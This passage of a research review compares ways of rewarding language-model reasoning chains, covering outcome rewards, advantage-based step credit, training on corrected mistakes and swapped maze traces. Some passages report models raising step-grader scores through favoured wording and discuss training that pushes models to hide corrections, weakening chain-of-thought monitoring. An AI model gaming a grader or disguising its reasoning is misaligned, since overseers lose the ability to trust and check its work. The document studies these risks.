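Liu and colleagues try to preserve exploration by rewarding correct opening steps. They found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of wrong solutions. For 8 of 30 AIME 2025 problems, a model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. The continuations gave it up to 1,024 more tries per problem, so some of these successes may have come from the extra tries alone. More convincingly, when given 128 attempts per problem, their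 trained models solved 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points more AIME problems at least once than models trained on outcomes did.

### Changing only the text

Training pressure on a model's visible text can make the text cleaner without changing what the model does. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model's scores from a step grader rose during training, but 43% of the gain disappeared when researchers rephrased its solutions, because much of the improvement was in wording that the grader scored highly.

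The risk is greatest when the model does not need its chain. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks and measured how much its answers changed when they cut its chains short. At the end of training, cutting the chains made little difference on 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the model made little use of its chains and the chains were uninformative, training it to answer without a chain worked about as well. If the answer does not depend on the chain, most errors in the chain are inert, and a penalty could remove them without making the model any better at the task. Supporters of penalties can still cite the study as evidence that outcome rewards do not guarantee useful reasoning.

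## Training that tolerates errors or scores steps by their effect

Developers who don't want to penalize every wrong step can reward only the final answer, train on chains that contain mistakes, or credit each step according to its effect on the answer. All three approaches can leave an inert error unpenalized, but they affect the rest of the chain differently.

### Rewarding only the answer

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, step labels have a limited advantage over a single reward at the end of a long chain. Step labels seem to carry much more information because a final reward does not show which steps earned it.

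In their model, each of a chain's H steps has a reward, and the rewards add up to the chain's total. Process data contain the reward for every step, while outcome data contain only the total. Jia and colleagues fit a function that assigns a reward to each step, choosing the one whose sums come closest to the recorded totals. Any training method that needs step rewards can then use these estimates. With N recorded chains, the error in predicting a new model's average reward is at most roughly

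H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K / δ) / N)

Here K is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and C measures how well the recorded chains cover what the new model does. To keep the bound constant, N has to grow with the cube of H. That growth is polynomial rather than exponential, and in this sense outcome data are no harder to learn from than process data. Still, by this bound, chains ten times as long would need 1,000 times as many examples.

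C is the largest ratio of how often the new model takes a given step from a given state to how often the recorded chains do. Suppose each chain has 20 choices between two options, the recorded chains choose at random, and the new model always picks the first option. If the state is only the number of the current choice, the new model picks each first option twice as often as the recorded chains do, so C is 2. But a language model's state is the whole text so far. After the last choice, only about one recorded chain in a million matches the new model's text, so C is about a million.

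Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they apply their result to a method that learns from preferences. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for language models. It also covers only chains collected in advance, not those that a model samples during training.

The theorem does not guarantee that steps will be valid. If the total reward depends only on the final answer, the false remark that 12 is prime carries no penalty with either kind of data. The fitted step rewards only have to give accurate totals, so they may not show which step went wrong. The theorem does not address the goal of making steps valid for their own sake.

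Jia and colleagues also proved that a step's advantage can serve as its reward. The advantages of a new model's steps add up, on average, to its expected reward minus the expected reward of the reference model used for the rollouts. The reference model's expected reward is fixed, so maximizing the total advantage also maximizes the original reward.

Before its first step in the resampling example, the model had a 0.90 chance of reaching 51. That chance was 0.95 after it wrote 96 and 0.45 after it wrote 98. If the model writes 96 and ends at 51, its total reward is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. If it writes 98, repairs the error and ends at 51, the total is −0.45 + 0.55, which is also 0.10. The penalty for the error is proportional to the risk it created, and the repair restores the lost reward. The remark about 12 receives a reward of about 0. This is a strong argument for scoring steps by their effect,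 although an error that the model nearly always makes would also have an advantage close to zero.

The chance of success after a step, which soft rollout labels estimate, is not a safe substitute for the step's advantage as a reward. Suppose a chain's chances of success after its three steps are 0.9, 0.9 and 0. Its rewards total 1.8, although it ends in a wrong answer. A chain with chances of 0.1, 0.1 and 1 ends in the right answer, but its rewards total 1.2. If the rewards were advantages and the starting chance were 0.5, the totals would be −0.5 for the first chain and +0.5 for the second. Jia and colleagues constructed a case in which the best strategy under the flawed reward falls short of the best possible result by at least a third of the reward scale.

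### Mistakes followed by corrections

Outcome rewards reinforce some chains that contain mistakes, so it matters what models learn from such text. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by pretraining small models on synthetic school mathematics problems. A program generated the solutions, which define one quantity after another. The most common reasoning mistake on these problems is to start defining a quantity before the values it depends on are known. The researchers inserted such false starts at random, each followed by a marker that means "go back".

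Another, easier method creates fake errors from correct solutions by copying the opening of a later step, inserting it too early and marking it as a mistake. Sometimes the step it marks is one the model could already have taken. The table shows average accuracy over all the test problems. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so models with more errors in their data trained on fewer problems.

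| Chance of an inserted error before each step | Real errors | Fake errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 74.6% |

The gains were largest on problems harder than any in training. Training problems needed at most 15 operations. On one set that needed 23, training with real errors at the 50% rate raised accuracy from 78% to 94%.

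The models did not learn to make many mistakes. At the 20% rate, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on hard problems. They also wrote almost no unnecessary calculations on most test sets. Hiding the false starts from the training signal made little difference. After most openings, a correct step was more likely than any particular error, so the models still favored correct steps.

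Recognizing a mistake was much easier than correcting it. Ye and colleagues added an error detector with 99% accuracy to a model trained on error-free solutions, and had the model rewrite any step the detector flagged. This only raised accuracy on one of the hardest sets from 78% to about 80%. Fine-tuning a small share of such a model's weights on corrected mistakes also helped little. At the 20% rate, average accuracy was between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the settings, compared with 96.2% for models trained on corrected mistakes throughout pretraining.

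Each inserted error stopped before the model had calculated a value, and the correction came immediately. The experiment supports keeping openly corrected mistakes in training data, but it does not show that uncorrected ones are safe. The collapse at a 50% rate of fake errors also suggests that marking too many correct steps as mistakes can do serious harm. Wu and colleagues had much less success training small models to correct planted errors, so the benefit may depend on the task or the stage of training.

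### Traces from another maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and trained models on chains unrelated to the problem. The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, each model wrote a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm, listing the squares the algorithm examined and their estimated distances. A program could check every operation in the trace.

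The researchers then shuffled the traces among the training problems, so that each maze came with its own correct path but the trace of a different maze. They trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 examples and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000. The table shows the share of mazes solved.

| Model and test | Trained on paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
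| Small model, mazes without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Small model, mazes with random walls | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes without loops | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar mazes with long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |

None of the models trained on swapped traces wrote a valid trace, but in the tests shown, the small ones did at least as well as those trained on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that performance does not depend on enforcing the meaning of a trace.

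The small models' results show that text can help without describing a solution. But correct traces are harder to write, because the model has to follow the search through its own maze, and this may explain part of the gap. Among the models trained on loop-free mazes, the one with correct traces produced a malformed trace in 35.8% of its responses, compared with 10.1% for the one with swapped traces.

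Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five types of maze tested, and swapped traces did worse than no traces on four. Irrelevant traces therefore added little or nothing for a model that could already learn the task from paths alone. Valmeekam and colleagues nonetheless describe Qwen3-8B's results as largely consistent with the others.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026) replies using the same family of mathematics problems as Ye and colleagues. Models trained on correct traces generalized much better to deeper problems than models trained on swapped or heavily shuffled traces. But shuffled traces that were never valid could still help models calculate answers, so a step may contribute to the answer without being a valid part of an argument.

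Training on corrected mistakes teaches a model different habits from training on irrelevant traces. In Ye and colleagues' data, the answer always followed from the steps left after correction, so a model could learn to use the chain and repair it. In the swapped data, the maze determined the answer and the trace was unrelated to it, so a model could learn to ignore what it wrote. Errors would be inert in both cases, but a correct chain would show how to solve the problem only in the first.

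### Crediting steps by their effect

Training can also encourage the steps that affect the answer. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, do this by changing the model rather than the text. This avoids the repairs and leftover text that complicate edits to a chain. To score a step, they do the following:

1. They cut the chain just before the step and have the model answer immediately.
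2. They train a copy of the model to make the step unlikely at that point, while keeping its predictions on other chains close to the original's.
3. They give the copy the same opening and measure its confidence in the answer from the first stage.

If ℓ is the average log-probability per token of that answer, the step's credit is

|ℓ_original − ℓ_copy|

Suppose the opening of a model's reasoning contains 12 × 8 = 96, and the model answers 51 when it has to answer at that point. If a copy trained not to write 96 + 6 = 102 is much less confident in 51, the original model was probably already using that addition internally.

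Li and colleagues scored the steps of 1,000 correct chains for each of two models and labeled the top 40% of steps important. They then trained a classifier to predict the labels, because retraining a copy for every step during reinforcement learning would take too much compute. The reward for a right answer was 1 minus a length penalty of up to 0.15.

Their method adjusts this reward only for steps in correct solutions. If a solution scores above the average of the other attempts, its unimportant steps get only 50% or 70% of the usual reinforcement, depending on the model. If it scores below that average, its important steps are not penalized.

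The table shows results on six mathematics benchmarks for two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. The middle row shows an earlier method that uses the same kind of length penalty but doesn't assign credit to steps.

| Training | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.5% | 7,754 | 69.4% | 6,557 |
| Outcome reward with length penalty | 62.2% | 4,046 | 73.7% | 4,233 |
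| Step credit added | 62.9% | 3,319 | 73.9% | 2,491 |

Most of the accuracy gain therefore seems to come from the reward for short, correct solutions. Step credit mainly made the chains shorter, by a further 18% and 41%. When Li and colleagues altered the text of steps instead of retraining copies, accuracy was similar but chains were longer. Outside mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens on a set of science questions, but its accuracy fell from 49.2% to 47.9%.

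Like the True-Thinking Score, this credit is an absolute value, so it identifies redundant steps rather than false ones. The remark that 12 is prime would probably get little credit, but so would a correct remark that the model doesn't need. Two errors that cancel could both get high credit, and in a correct solution the method would then protect them from the length penalty.

Zhao and colleagues, who devised the True-Thinking Score, used a simpler method of crediting steps by their effect. They deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps from 300 of Nemotron3-Nano-30B's chains and trained the model on what remained. This shortened its chains on competition problems. On grade-school problems, it raised accuracy from 76% to 87% and cut the average length from 349 tokens to 279. Part of that gain in accuracy may have come from clearer answers rather than better reasoning, because a model that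 gets 88% of competition problems right would normally do better than 76% on much easier ones.

The choice of steps to remove seemed to matter. On the competition problems, training on chains that the model had written concisely from examples gave a similar length to training on the pruned chains (496 tokens compared with 488), but lower accuracy (79% compared with 88%).

### Making the answer depend on the steps

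*LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) aims to increase the effect of reasoning steps on the answer. It replaces each step of a chain with an irrelevant fact in the same style, has the model rewrite the rest, and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. It then trains the model on the rewritten continuations, giving more weight to those with larger drops.

In the pencil chain, the program might replace 12 × 8 = 96 with 9 × 7 = 63. If the model ignores the 63 and still reaches 51, the example scores low and is likely to be discarded. If the model continues with 63 + 6 = 69, the example is more likely to be kept. Swaroop and colleagues drop examples that score below 0.5 because the model typically ignored the planted step or corrected itself in them. The filter therefore removes examples in which the model recovers and so makes the error inert.

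The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three models. An effect of 1.33 means that replacing a step made the original answer about 3.8 times less likely on average (geometric mean).

| Test | Effect before | Effect after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 1.33 | 90% | 87% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 0.54 | 0.98 | 97% | 95% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 0.09 | 0.45 | 87% | 91% |

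The effect of the steps rose for all three models on all three tests. It also rose under two other measures, one that left the later steps unchanged and one that cut the chain short. But the comparison models had been fine-tuned only on final answers, which may have made them rely less on their chains and widened the gap.

Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, although Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%. They limit the loss by adding the correct answer to the highest-scoring examples. When they gave those answers no weight in training, the effect measured for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K rose to 3.14, but the model's accuracy was only 39%. Adding a correct answer to a derailed chain is an odd remedy because it could teach a model to disregard its steps, though the measured effects went up.

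If this kind of training makes a model rely more on its steps, a mistake in those steps gives a reader better reason to doubt the answer, but it is also more likely to make the answer wrong. Swaroop and colleagues did not test how the trained models respond to their own errors, so the size of this added risk is unknown. They also warn that a model could appear more faithful than it is, because the training optimizes indirect measures of faithfulness.

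### Keeping errors or tidying them away

Tolerating errors is most clearly risky when people use the chain as an explanation. An engineer, for example, may look for the cause of a failure in a passage that had no effect. More careful reading may not help. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, the share of correct answers that had an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on those with 23. On the longest problems, half of the invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic.

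Jia and Mu's results suggest that errors that are inert on easy problems may matter on harder ones. An outcome reward on easy problems would do little to discourage these errors. Self-conditioning could add to the harm if it occurs within chains.

Tidying reasoning chains can also do harm. Most of von Recum and colleagues' models became less accurate after a paraphrase that removed doubt. Training on polished chains might have a similar effect, because a model trained without false starts has little chance to learn to recover from them. The strongest evidence for this concern comes from Ye and colleagues, whose models did better when trained on corrected mistakes than on perfect solutions.

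However, shorter chains are not necessarily worse. After training, Li and colleagues' models left out some checks and repeated derivations but were more accurate on average. These experiments did not test whether the models could still recover from mistakes. A check that has no effect on an ordinary chain may correct one that contains a mistake, and a score computed only from correct chains barely reflects this benefit. Before deleting such checks, developers could plant an error earlier in the chain and test whether the check then changes the answer.

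For that reason, uncorrected errors seem a better target for penalties than all visible errors. Penalizing "12 × 8 = 98, wait, that is 96" as heavily as a final answer of 52 encourages the model to hide its corrections. An advantage reward avoids this by giving credit for the correction. Still, neither an advantage reward nor an outcome reward would discourage the false remark about 12, so a developer who cares about readers would need a separate check for such statements.

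### Leaving the chain unscored

Some researchers would leave the chain out of the reward, because scoring it can clean up the text without improving the reasoning. In 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued for keeping chains of thought readable so that people can monitor models for unsafe behavior, and called this opportunity fragile. Their argument implies that a visible error may be more useful than an error-free step that the model learned to write because a grader rewarded it.

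Valmeekam and colleagues argue against trusting a model's written steps, because no theory connects the meaning of the steps to the answer, and any match between the two may be a coincidence of the training data. They recommend having a separate system verify the solution.

Leaving the chain unscored removes one incentive to disguise errors, but one of their experiments shows that the chain's validity can still fall when training rewards only the outcome. They gave the models trained on correct traces further reinforcement learning that rewarded solutions, not traces. On mazes with random walls, one model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, validity on that type of maze stayed at about 98%.

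The swapped traces are weaker evidence against monitoring in general. They show that a model trained on irrelevant text can learn to write irrelevant text. In models trained on ordinary solutions, altering numbers in the chain often changes the answer, as Yee and colleagues found with GPT-4, so at least part of the chain can be informative. Researchers have to measure how much of it is informative for each model and task.

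Maze solutions are also easier to check than most work. A program can quickly follow a proposed path, but there may be no reliable way to check a medical recommendation or a long-term plan, and a reviewer may then have only the reasoning to examine. Developers can still use a step grader in such cases without training on its scores. The grader could flag doubtful steps for the reviewer or choose among several finished solutions, and the model would have no direct incentive to write reasoning that scores well.
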